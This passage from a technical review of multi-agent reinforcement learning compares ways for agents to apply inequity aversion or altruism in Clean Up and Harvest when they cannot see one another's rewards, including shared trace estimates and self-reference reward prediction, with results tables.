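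Designers sometimes keep rewards separate on purpose. *Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes robots that work in different regions and receive rewards that depend on their location. It also suggests giving each agent only part of the reward function, so that none can reveal the whole. *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise keeps each reward local to protect the privacy of that agent's goal. Hughes and colleagues cite privacy as a reason a designer may be unable to train agents on the group's total reward. Their penalty requires even more information than the total, because it compares individual agents' rewards.

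Agents could report their own rewards, but a selfish agent would have an incentive to report fewer apples than it had eaten. This could make the averse agents appear further ahead and lead them to leave more for it. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta et al., 2026) also objects that giving agents access to one another's rewards already builds some cooperation into the problem.

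An observer could also infer rewards from behaviour. But different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows how altruistic each agent is. To resolve it, the observer has to see the agents in more than one group.

### Passing estimates from agent to agent

Demir and colleagues' third change limits which traces an agent can read. Each agent stores an estimate of every other agent's rescaled trace and when that estimate was last current. It reads the traces of agents in view directly. For an agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate that any visible agent has. An eater might therefore learn about a distant cleaner from another eater that saw the cleaner ten steps ago.

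In Coins, each agent sees the whole grid, so agents have nothing to pass on. In Harvest, each agent sees an 11-by-11 area, and the average age of the estimates soon fell to a low level. Groups with all three changes cooperated more than groups with the standard penalty and access to every trace. The method needs less information than the standard penalty, but agents must still disclose their traces to anyone who can see them.

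Old estimates could be a greater problem in Clean Up, where cleaners spend long periods away from the orchard. Ignoring the rescaling, if a cleaner has a trace of 4 when it leaves the orchard and the decay factor is 0.96, its trace falls to about 0.5 after 50 steps. Agents that have received no update on the cleaner still use 4, so they would underestimate their lead over it when the penalty should be encouraging them to help it. Reducing stored estimates at the same rate as the traces would correct this as long as the cleaner ate nothing while out of sight.

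### Judging others by one's own rewards

In Mohamed and colleagues' method, called self-reference, agents have no access to each other's rewards. Each agent trains a small network to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies this network to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's place. The agent adds these estimates up into a trace, which it uses in the ordinary inequity penalty.

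An agent that mostly cleans soon has few recent examples of eating. To keep its network from losing its estimate of an apple's value, the agent stores up to 2,048 of its own past steps with a nonzero reward and keeps training on them. The penalty stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the network learns. During training, agents receive one another's observations and actions, but afterwards each acts only on its own observation. Every agent evaluates every other agent's experience, so computation grows with the square of the group's size.

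In Clean Up, inequity-averse groups of five earned 1,353 with self-reference and 964 with true rewards. The self-reference groups also had the look-ahead, so the difference does not show that estimates are better than true rewards. The comparison is cleaner for altruistic groups, which earned 1,512 ± 140 with estimates and 1,530 ± 289 with true rewards, both without the look-ahead, so the estimates were an adequate substitute.

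Estimating rewards was harder in Harvest, where the network had to use image features that the policy had learned for a different purpose, and the 50-point fines dominated the network's training.

Self-reference also solves the problem of units for agents A and B. B values both agents' apples at 2, so it estimates both traces at 10. A estimates both at 5. Neither agent sees a gap, because each in effect compares the number of apples eaten. In the experiment where two agents valued apples at 2, the poorest agent earned 224 in inequity-averse groups with self-reference and the look-ahead, but 117 in those with true rewards.

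The estimates are less useful when agents earn rewards from different events. If one agent were rewarded for clean water, a second agent that knew only the value of apples would estimate the first agent's reward as low, however clean the river was.

Morri and colleagues use a related idea in two-player games, including a simplified Clean Up. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action, then uses its own value estimates to value the result from the partner's position. It adds this value to its own to cooperate, but can switch to a policy that subtracts it if the partner exploits the agent. An agent that only dislikes being ahead cannot respond to a free rider this way. Morri and colleagues have not yet extended the method to larger groups.

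### In the reward or in the policy update

As in Escape Room, inequity aversion did worse in Clean Up when Mohamed and colleagues put it in the policy update instead of the reward. In the update version, agent $i$ gives each step a score $q_i$ for how much better than expected things went for it. It also works out a score $q_j$ for each other agent, using its own critic and reward estimates. With α = 0, the weight on its action is

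$$\Psi_i = \left(1-\frac{\beta m}{N-1}\right)q_i + \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ \text{behind}\ i} q_j$$

where $m$ is the number of agents behind it. The table compares the results for groups of five in Clean Up.

| Motive | Others' rewards | Where the motive enters | Collective return | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | True | Reward | 964 ± 107 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | Estimated, with look-ahead | Reward | 1,353 ± 93 | 252 |
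| Inequity aversion | Estimated | Update | 590 ± 188 | 40 |
| Altruism | True | Reward | 1,530 ± 289 | 0 |
| Altruism | Estimated | Update | 1,286 ± 141 | 83 |

Suppose that β = 0.5 and an agent is ahead of all four others. Its own score then counts for half, and each of the others' scores counts for an eighth. If the agent eats an apple and its own score is positive, the part of the update that comes from its own score still makes eating more probable. The others' scores could make eating less probable, but much of what happens to the other agents on a given step is unrelated to this agent's action, and the effect of those unrelated events averages out over many updates.

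The size of the lead doesn't matter either, because the formula depends only on who is ahead. The critic also doesn't learn that being far ahead is undesirable, as it can when a larger lead lowers the agent's reward.

Altruism works better in the update because it doesn't depend on penalising an agent for being ahead. The agent gives more weight to actions followed by gains for others. Altruistic groups of this kind also did well when each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window. They earned about 1,280 without memory and 1,725 with it, far more than the inequity-averse groups with the look-ahead, which collapsed under the same conditions. The evidence from Clean Up therefore favours altruism in the update over a penalty for being ahead if agents can see neither one another's rewards nor the whole map.
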